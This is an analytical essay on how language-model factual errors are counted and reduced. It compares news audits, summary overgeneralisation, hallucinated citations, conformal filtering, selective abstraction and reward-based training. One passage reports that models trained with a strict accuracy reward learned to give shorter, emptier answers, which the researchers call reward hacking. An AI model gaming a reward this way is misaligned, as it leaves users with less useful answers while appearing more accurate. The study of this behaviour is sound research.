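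The accuracy figure combines gist errors and detail errors. When asked who the pope was, some assistants named Francis after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. That is a gist error, because the name was all the user had asked for. The accuracy figure also includes wrong numbers and dates in answers whose main point was right. Without separate counts, we cannot tell from the 20% how many people would have been misinformed about the news.

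Sourcing has a large effect on the overall ranking. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, and sourcing problems in 72%. When an assistant credits a broadcaster with a claim the broadcaster never made, it harms the broadcaster's reputation, and a reader who trusts the broadcaster may believe the claim for the wrong reason. A reader who only wants to know what happened may not care that a link goes to the wrong article.

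An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, comes closer to separating gist errors from detail errors. BBC journalists reviewed assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong statements, numbers or dates. Of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or absent from the article. Some of the altered quotations might pass the *Masson* test because they kept the original meaning. An editor would still object, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own.

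The study also found a gist error that could affect people's health. Gemini wrote that the National Health Service advised smokers to quit using methods other than vaping, but the service recommends vaping as one way to stop. A smoker who believed the answer might give up a method that could have worked.

Both audits tested products from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's assistants. They still show how a single headline rate can combine very different errors. The EBU and BBC figure of 45%, for example, includes broken links as well as answers that name a dead pope as the current one.

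### Two words in an advertisement

A well-known detail error by a chatbot appeared in a February 2023 advertisement introducing Google's Bard. In response to a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could share with a nine-year-old, Bard said that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had already taken such a picture in 2004 with a telescope in Chile.

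Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, note that Bard could have avoided the error by saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of exoplanets. That statement is true and would still have told the child about a discovery, so Bard's error was a detail error under the implication test.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value "in the wake of" Bard's debut, according to Goren and colleagues, who use the incident to argue that being too specific in the wrong place can have dramatic consequences. The timing supports a connection but doesn't prove that two words caused the loss. On the same day, Google held a presentation that disappointed investors, and Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before. Investors who already feared that Google was falling behind may have treated the mistake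 as confirmation.

Even if the error did cause much of the fall, the loss would be a poor measure of how serious the error was for a reader. A child who believed Bard would have been wrong about a date in the history of astronomy. The mistake was expensive because Google had chosen that answer to persuade people that Bard was reliable, and astronomers could publicly refute it within hours.

### Summaries that generalise too far

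A summary of research can get the main point wrong without including any false detail. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for conclusions broader than those in the original text. They tested ten models and analysed 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading journals.

They counted three kinds of change. A summary might drop a limit on who or what a finding covers, turning "some patients in this trial" into "patients". It might change the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was effective" in a study "is effective" in the summary. Or it might turn a finding into a recommendation. Suppose a six-week trial tested a new drug on 100 adults with depression, all under 40, and 62 improved. A summary could correctly report that 62 of 100 improved and still overgeneralize by concluding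 that the drug works for depression.

DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralised conclusion. Newer models in the test tended to do worse than older ones, though none of the models tested is recent now.

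Leaving out a qualifier can make a claim stronger, so shorter, vaguer wording did not prevent errors in these summaries. "The drug helped most adults in this trial" implies "the drug helped some people", so a summary can safely make that vaguer claim. The trial result does not imply "the drug helps people with depression", which sounds less precise but also covers patients nobody studied.

The present tense may often be only a convention. Researchers write "these results show that the drug reduces pain", and few doctors would read that as a claim about every patient. A broader conclusion may also be true, if other trials support it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries went beyond the paper. Summaries that do so are hallucinations in the sense used for summarisation, but they are not necessarily false. Still, the missing limit may be the most important part of the paper for a clinician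 deciding whether a result applies to a patient of 80.

Invented references are the opposite kind of failure, since a paper's conclusion may be sound even if some of the works it cites do not exist. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, which fits the earlier finding that experts rarely notice invented citations unprompted. The false references also tended to credit already prominent scholars, and men in particular. These errors do little harm to readers who want only the result, but researchers whose work should have been cited lose some recognition.

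### Why easy-to-check errors dominate the counts

Yin chose to study citations because they are "uniquely verifiable". A program can search for a title and show that no such work exists, but it cannot as easily check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a summary has overstated a finding. The result is good evidence that invented references are common, but not that they are more common or more harmful than overgeneralised conclusions.

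Court databases have the same bias, because they include an error only if an opponent notices it and a judge mentions it. Free Law Project's lookup tool checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find, but noticing a misdescribed case takes a careful reader. For example, 100 briefs might cite an invented case and 400 might misdescribe a real one. If opponents catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and judges mention every error they catch, a database will contain 90 invented cases and 40 misdescribed ones, so the less common error will appear more common.

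For the same reason, a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that filings are becoming more accurate. Robert reports that the number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools. Part of the fall may be temporary, since he keeps adding older decisions. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added must be from earlier quarters. If lawyers now run every citation through a lookup tool, invented cases will disappear from briefs much faster than misdescriptions of real ones.

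The collections cannot supply error rates either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents together. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often. Lawyers may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that look more like ordinary legal writing.

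The EBU and BBC audit avoids part of this problem because journalists examined every answer in a sample, whether or not anyone had complained. But they could still check a link faster than they could judge whether an answer omitted something essential. To compare the two kinds of error fairly, auditors would have to sample answers at random and spend as long reading the cited cases and papers as they now spend confirming that those sources exist.

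## What happens when models are made less specific

A language model can get the day of someone's birth wrong but the year right. Researchers have used this to make answers more accurate by replacing uncertain details with vaguer claims instead of deleting them. The edited answers contain fewer false claims than the originals and keep more information than answers with those details deleted. But few of the experiments measured whether the answers got the main point right, and some edits left an answer so vague that it had no main point.

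### Right about the year, wrong about the day

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, an American professor, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the wrong day and month but the right year. A test that accepts only the full date would give the model no credit for the correct year.

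GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels") is a test that lists correct answers to each question from most to least specific. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The test has 12,452 questions with about three answers each. A language model wrote the less specific answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. When its creators checked 358 answers by hand, all were true, although a few were trivial or in the wrong order.

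An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. A second score, informativeness, rewards more specific matches. If the most specific match is at position *i*, the score is:

informativeness = e^(−*λ*(*i* − 1))

An answer that matches nothing scores zero. The constant *λ* sets how quickly the score falls as answers become less specific. If *λ* is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

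Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to produce coarser answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the samples. If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, it writes "I don't know". For Bils, the result should be "1958".

The experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model. Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers by only about 5 percentage points, because the models tended to give exact answers even when these were wrong. The increase for DRAG's answers was nearly 20 points. These gains are direct evidence that a model can be right at a coarse level while being wrong at a fine one.

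The 20 points compare two ways of scoring the same answers, so they overstate how far DRAG reduced errors. For the smaller model, the share of wrong answers fell from 50% with ordinary decoding to 35–37% with DRAG. Correct but less specific answers rose from about 5% to 20%, and the model declined to answer 7% of the time. The share of exactly correct answers must therefore have fallen from about 45% to about 37%, which means DRAG also removed some details that the model would have got right. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced errors about as much, but it then declined to answer about 20% of the questions.

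The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. As Wikipedia page views fell, accuracy at the most specific level dropped steeply, while accuracy levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. This fits the theory that models make errors about particulars that were rare in their training data. But coarse answers are easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, so some of the gain may come from good guesses about people on whom the model has no information.

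Some coarser answers also do not answer the question. The list for "Who is the author of The Adding Machine?" runs from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" to "a playwright". By the implication test, a model that named the wrong playwright would still have made a gist error, because "a playwright" does not identify who wrote the play. The 20-point gain therefore includes some answers that are true but useless, along with many like "1958" that would satisfy most readers.

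### Deleting uncertain claims

A simpler approach is to leave out whatever the model is unsure of. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 answer a question, split the answer into claims, and count how many of five new answers to the same question contained each claim. A program deleted the claims whose counts fell below a threshold, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a new text.

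To set the threshold, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of answers people have already checked:

1. For each checked answer, find the lowest safe threshold, above which no false claim survives.
2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. For an error rate of at most *α*, use the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of checked answers.

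With 49 checked answers and a target of 80%, the program uses the 40th threshold. The safe threshold for a new answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions in the order, so the 40th threshold has a 40 in 50 chance of being high enough. This holds only if the new questions resemble the checked ones.

The method raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. One biography gave the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy's date and place of birth. The filtered version doesn't mention his birth, because the program could only keep or delete a claim and could not shorten the date to just the year.

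Stricter targets can leave most answers empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied a similar filter to answers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote after searching for evidence. Without the filter, 65% of its answers to a set of real search queries contained only supported claims. With a target of 95%, only 17% of answers still had any content, and 89% of those contained only supported claims. Empty answers count as successes because they contain no false claims, so about 98% of the filtered answers succeeded (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89).

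At the 95% target, between 17% and 60% of answers kept at least one claim, across two models and three sets of questions. The small calibration sets probably made this worse. With 30 checked answers, the threshold's position is 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30, so the program had to use the highest threshold in the set. A single false claim with a high score could therefore raise the threshold enough to remove every claim from most of the other answers.

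Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee also failed when the questions differed from those used for calibration. They propose a measure that comes close to checking whether the gist survives. Among answers that originally contained enough correct information to answer the question, it measures the share that still do after filtering. A filter can remove a wrong main point but cannot supply the right one. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise describes filtering as selection rather than correction.

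### Turning a hundred guesses into one vaguer claim

Deletion is of little use for a short answer, because there may be only one claim to delete. Conformal linguistic calibration, a method from Jiang and colleagues, instead turns the model's own guesses into a vaguer statement. For questions from SimpleQA, the procedure was:

1. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answers the same question 100 times.
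2. A language model lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how many of the 100 samples match each one.
3. Starting with the most common answer, a language model adds the answers most similar to it. This produces a series of nested sets, each containing the one before, that cover more and more of the samples.
4. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that should fit every answer inside it and none outside.
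5. The researchers use half of the questions to find how many samples a set must cover for the error rate to stay below a target.

The third step adds answers by similarity because similar answers are easier to describe together. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. In the fourth step, the prompt presents the answers to GPT-4o as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o tended to ignore answers it recognised as false, so its claim reflected its own answer rather than the range of Llama's guesses.

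Let *λ* be the number of samples a set must cover and *R(λ)* the error rate of the resulting claims. The last step uses a statistical test to find values of *λ* for which *R(λ)* is at most the target *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *α*. The researchers test the values because a wider set does not always produce a claim that is more likely to be true.

Their example about Pepi Litman, a Yiddish singer, shows why. The model's most common guess for her birthplace was Kyiv. The method then described what wider sets of guesses had in common. The first description was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and the next, for a still wider set, dropped "central or eastern". Litman came from Tarnopol, now Ternopil, in western Ukraine, so the first description is vaguer than "Kyiv" but still wrong, and the next is true only if Ternopil counts as a major centre. "Ukraine"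 alone would have been shorter and safer, but the method seems to have mentioned a major center because the guesses were large, famous cities.

Accuracy on the other half of the questions fell within the guaranteed range for both SimpleQA and a set of real search queries. Simply telling Llama to be less specific worked less well, because it often replaced a name with "someone" or "something" regardless of how uncertain it was. But accuracy is a weak test of this method, because under the grading instructions "Somebody wrote it" counts as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model could therefore score very well with uninformative answers.

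Jiang and colleagues then used 3,770 of the rewritten claims to fine-tune Llama 3 8B as an editor. The editor takes a claim and a confidence level and returns a version that should be safe to state at that level. It made biographies more accurate, although its training data contained none of these biographies. It also followed the requested confidence level better than the original Llama did.

| Original claim | When told to be "somewhat confident" | When told to be "confident" |
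|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on 4 July 1776 | No change | No change |
| Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 | He was born in 1994 | He was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate" |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | The number could be anything from 0 to 143 | The number is a positive integer |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date of his death is uncertain or not known |

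The first row and the first edit of Díaz's birthday are sensible. The second edit of his birthday contains almost no information, and the original claim does not imply it, so it is not really a coarser version. The edit about Rackemann, an Australian cricketer, is true but useless. The last edit about Imai, a Japanese film director, may be the worst, because it turns the model's uncertainty into a claim about the world. If a reference book gives the date of his death, the editor has replaced one false claim with another.

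### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues also replace claims, but apply the method to each claim in a long answer. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and scores those too. A program keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then joins the selected claims into a new text.

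In a manual check of 582 steps in the series, 96.2% were less specific than the step before and followed from it, as intended.

To measure what an edit costs, Goren and colleagues estimate how much each claim narrows the possibilities. Let |*E*| be the number of things of the relevant type and |*E_c*| the number for which the claim *c* would be true. The information in the claim is:

*I(c)* = 1 − log |*E_c*| / log |*E*|

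Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a score of about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "she is a person", scores zero.

The counts are rough, since Wikidata leaves out most people. For 100 claims, the scores correlated at 0.80 with scores based on a human annotator's estimates, and half were within 0.05 of them. The formula measures specificity, not importance. "Is alive" rules out far fewer people than "was born in London", but it may be all a reader wants to know.

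Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original. Risk is the share of claims that evidence does not support, which is one minus factual precision. A biography of the film director George Cukor, written by the open model gpt-oss-20b, shows how raising the threshold changes both:

| Confidence threshold | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 100% |
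| 75 | 38.2% | 68.2% |
| 98 | 16.7% | 17.9% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. A smaller area under the curve means lower risk on average for the same amount of information. The next table shows how much selective abstraction reduced this area compared with deleting the same uncertain claims. The biography prompts came from FActScore and the others from LongFact. The last three columns give the results of a usefulness test.

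| Model | Reduction in area, biographies | Reduction in area, LongFact | Edited answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.22% | 11.25% | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.47% | 9.93% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Average or total | 20.68% | 13.24% | 58 | 21 | 21 |

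Selective abstraction beat deletion for every model on both sets of prompts. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing claims at all, and less from the ordered series of alternatives. Selective abstraction had only a small advantage over freely revising each uncertain claim, with areas 7.13% smaller on biographies and 8.28% smaller on LongFact. A version of DRAG adapted to long answers did much worse, with risk at the same coverage an average of 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 higher on LongFact.

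In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took an average of 109 seconds to write an answer and 281 seconds with the extra steps of selective abstraction. At a threshold of 80, the edited answers kept 76% of the information, and risk fell from 81% to 64%, so most of the remaining claims were still unsupported. A model that chose the right level of detail by itself would avoid the extra steps, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to do this.

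### Whether readers prefer the result

To test usefulness, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 100 pairs of original and edited answers, three times each, without telling it which answer was which. They instructed it to take the point of view of the person who had asked the question and to consider both accuracy and relevant detail. The majority of its judgments favoured the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties.

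This result is mainly evidence of what a language model predicts people will find useful. The only human annotator judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority answer on 25. That is reasonable agreement, but one person's judgments cannot show what readers in general prefer.

The result also reverses for GPT-5.2, the strongest model. It had the largest reduction in area on biographies, yet the judge preferred its original answers in 12 of the 15 pairs that were not ties. If the judge had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 3.5% of the time. Goren and colleagues suggest that the two versions were often equally accurate and the original had more detail. The edited version won when it removed an important error and kept enough of the core answer.

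The percentages in the table don't show how few errors there were to remove. On biographies, the area for GPT-5.2 fell from 11.64 to 7.49 (on a scale where 100 means every claim was false at every level of coverage), while for gpt-oss-120b it fell from 60.43 to 44.56. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-5.2, so their readers may lose more from vagueness than they gain in accuracy. Obscure subjects could be an exception, since even strong models are likely to get details wrong there.

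### Errors that vagueness cannot repair

All these methods depend on the model being less sure of its false claims than of its true ones. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, a randomly chosen true claim had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one only 74% of the time. Confident errors survive even strict thresholds. Qwen3-4B Thinking wrote in a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey that he was picked 14th in the 2009 draft, but the Oakland Raiders picked him seventh. The error remained at a threshold of 99, although the text had by then lost almost three-quarters of its information.

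A wrong main point is harder to repair, even if the model is unsure of it. Making the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin vaguer would not produce a true answer, so selective abstraction could only drop it. That would remove dangerous advice but leave the reader without an answer. Less specific wording can fix detail errors, as the implication test defines them, but a gist error requires better knowledge or reasoning, or at least an admission that the model does not know. This difference in remedies gives some support to the distinction between the two kinds of error.

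Editing can also make a correct main point vague. Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b whether it is ever justified to judge people primarily by their intentions. The original conclusion was that most decisions require "a balanced view that weighs both intention and outcome". After editing at a threshold of 90, the conclusion was only that most decisions require "a consideration that weighs relevant factors". The edited version is hard to dispute, but it no longer takes a position. Because the program applies the same threshold to every claim, it may remove the one claim that answers the question and keep trivia to which the model assigns higher confidence.

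Sometimes the reader needs the detail. Changing "a usual starting dose of warfarin is 50 mg" to "people take warfarin by mouth" removes a dangerous error, but someone with a new prescription still wouldn't know how much to take. If the model had written the correct dose but had low confidence in it, the same edit would have removed the right answer.

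## What training does to detail and to the main point

Training can teach a language model to leave out doubtful details or state them less precisely, without the extra editing steps that selective abstraction needs. In several experiments, this training made models' claims more accurate, but in some of them the answers also got worse. None of the experiments shows that a model becomes more reliable about the main point by giving up its knowledge of details.

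A model could trade detail for reliability in three ways:

- state fewer details, so that there are fewer to get wrong;
- state coarser details, such as a year instead of a date;
- know fewer details, and use the space or training effort this saves to learn the main points better.

Training a model to state fewer or coarser details changes only what it says. To turn its wrong advice about ibuprofen into right advice, training would have to change what the model knows, trading knowledge of details for a better grasp of the main point.

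### Rewarding accurate claims

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this method on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether it could make fewer errors without stating fewer facts. If VeriScore finds *T* claims in an answer and evidence for *F* of them, the reward is:

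reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* set the weights of detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six test sets. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the original model.

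| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
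| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers won fewer than half of their comparisons. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail and reduced their wins further. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

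In the warfarin example, version B gives the wrong year of approval and has nine supported claims out of ten, so its first term is 9/11, or 0.82. An answer that omits the ibuprofen warning has nine out of nine, so its first term is 9/10, or 0.90. Training on precision alone would favour this second answer, even though it does not tell the reader what to do. With *μ* at 0.1, version B would score 0.92 if the judge preferred it to the reference answer, and would then score higher than the second answer unless the judge also preferred that one to the reference.

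The relevance reward raised precision by 23.1 points. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose by 23%, which is better than simply trading detail for accuracy.

However, the number of comparisons won does not measure gist errors. A judge may prefer an answer for its style, and a judge that believed ibuprofen was safe with warfarin might prefer version A. No humans checked the results. The experiment shows that the accuracy of claims and the quality of answers can move in opposite directions, but it does not show how many answers got the main point wrong.

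### Short answers as a way to avoid errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward. A long answer earned 1 point if evidence supported every claim in it and 0 if not. It then lost up to 0.2 points for giving too little information and up to 0.2 for poor formatting.

A reward of 1 for an entirely correct answer and 0 for any other favors short answers. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is entirely right 54% of the time and one with 10 claims 74% of the time. Even after a penalty of 0.1 for lack of detail, the shorter answer gets a higher average reward (0.64 against 0.54).

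The models learned to write less. To show how many correct claims were lost, the table lists the average number of correct claims, calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct.

| Model and test | Correct claims per answer, before and after | Wrong claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
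| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Training removed about ten errors per answer on biographies, where most of Qwen's original claims were wrong, and added a correct claim. On LongFact, where the model was already right 90% of the time, it lost about three correct claims for every error it avoided. The tradeoff would presumably be worse for a stronger model.

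Wang and colleagues call the worst of this "reward hacking" and tried two other ways to encourage fuller answers. One gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. It hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many falsehoods that the judge preferred the short new ones. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three long-answer tests.

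Their results on short questions show the effect on gist errors, since every wrong answer on SimpleQA is a gist error. Qwen learned to decline questions, which cut its wrong answers from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. In a separate test, researchers put an instruction to admit ignorance in only half of the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model never declined an unanswerable question.

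Training can counter evasion more precisely by rewarding a model for including specific facts in its answer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) listed these facts by sampling eight answers per question from the original model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removing duplicates and unimportant facts. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-14B both for including the listed facts and for making claims that a second model scored as likely to be true.

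Training with the truth score alone raised precision on one set of questions about Wikipedia topics from 43.5% to 72.4%, but lowered recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. Training with both rewards raised precision to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%. On LongFact, the model won 36.8% of comparisons with the truth score alone and 94.6% with both. Since the checklist came from the model's own answers, the improvement did not require new knowledge. But all checklist items count equally, so contradicting the ibuprofen warning would lower the reward no more than contradicting any other item.

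### Letting the user set the level

A user might prefer to choose how much detail to give up. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factuality on Demand* by adding an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident" to requests for biographies. To make training examples, they had Mistral 7B write a biography and judge whether each fact in it was true. They then deleted the facts it was least sure of until the share of correct ones reached the requested level. They trained the model on 3,302 such examples and tested it on biographies of 183 other people.

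| Method | Reached 80% when asked for 80% | Reached 90% when asked for 90% | Reached 100% when asked for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction without training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training made the model respond to the accuracy setting, but a user cannot take the percentage literally. Even at the 100% setting, more than three-quarters of the biographies contained an error. A user who wanted 90% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%, because at least 23.6% of the biographies at the 100% setting reached 90% accuracy, compared with 12.6% at the 90% setting.

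The method deletes facts and never makes them less specific, so it tests the effect of stating fewer details. Like selective abstraction, it could drop an important fact and keep a trivial one. The experiment measured only the number of facts and the share that were correct, so it cannot show how often this happened.

### Rewards tied to the question

Rewards can also lead models to say too much. Developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, as in HealthBench, and reward an answer according to the weighted share it meets. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical questions. Coverage of the criteria rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers.

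Their alternative, called FORK, also checks every sentence. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the grader divides equally among the sentences that address it, so four sentences that repeat a warning get a quarter of a point each. A sentence with enough credit counts as necessary. If *P* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and *R* is the weighted coverage of the criteria, the reward is:

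reward = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

With *β* at 1, coverage fell slightly to 32.5%, but *P* rose from 25.5% to 53.2% and the answers won 68.0% of comparisons. The abstract compares that 68.0% with 10.6%, the result for a stronger baseline that adds criteria during training. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with the standard reward to 74.1%.

This reward comes closer than a plain precision score to prioritising the main point. Suppose the criteria for the ibuprofen question include the warning but not the year of approval. Calling ibuprofen safe would lower both coverage and precision. A sentence about the year would count as unnecessary whether it was right or wrong, so training would favour leaving it out. But a sentence about the starting dose would also count as unnecessary unless someone had written a criterion for it, so the reward would penalise 50 mg no more than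 5 mg.

A grader gave FORK and the original model similar scores for factual correctness, and gave FORK higher scores for completeness and safety, so FORK's wins over the original model also do not show that it made fewer false statements. FORK did score higher on correctness than the models trained only to cover criteria.

Rewarding only the final answer causes a different problem. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. Li and Ng then read 200 cases that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. Rewarding correct final answers, mostly on mathematics and code, had evidently not made the main point more reliable on questions of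 fact.

Li and Ng propose rewarding the answer and the reasoning together. A correct final answer earns 1 point. Each sentence of reasoning scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the answer's score plus the average of the sentence scores. They report fewer hallucinations and better results in mathematics. But a wrong answer with fully supported reasoning would earn 1, while a right answer with fully contradicted reasoning would earn 0, so a response with the correct main point does not always earn the higher reward.

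### Training models to be less precise

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* tests whether a model can learn to give less precise details. The researchers asked four models when and where famous people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared, or "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. For example, Gemma 4 31B originally gave the film director David Lean's date of death as 20 April 1991. After training it gave April 1991, which is correct, since he died on 16 April.

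A model scored only on accuracy would do best by answering every question with a century. The researchers therefore also measured utility, which is −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and between 0 and 1 for a right one, depending on how far it narrows the possibilities. An exact date scores 1 and a year about 0.54. If a model is certain of the year, guessing the exact date raises its expected utility only if the guess is right more than 77% of the time.

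The table gives the results for dates. For the "shortened" columns, a program cut the original answers to the single level of detail that gave the best utility, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: shortened | Accuracy: trained | Utility × 100: original | Utility × 100: shortened | Utility × 100: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
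| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Most of Ministral's wrong dates had the right year, so they were only detail errors for a reader who wanted the year. Training made its answers much more accurate, but cutting its old answers down to the year would have helped at least as much. This suggests that the model got better at choosing how much detail to give, and there is no evidence that it knew the years any better.

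A model's answers can also all agree and still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893, so Gemma learned to state the wrong year in training.

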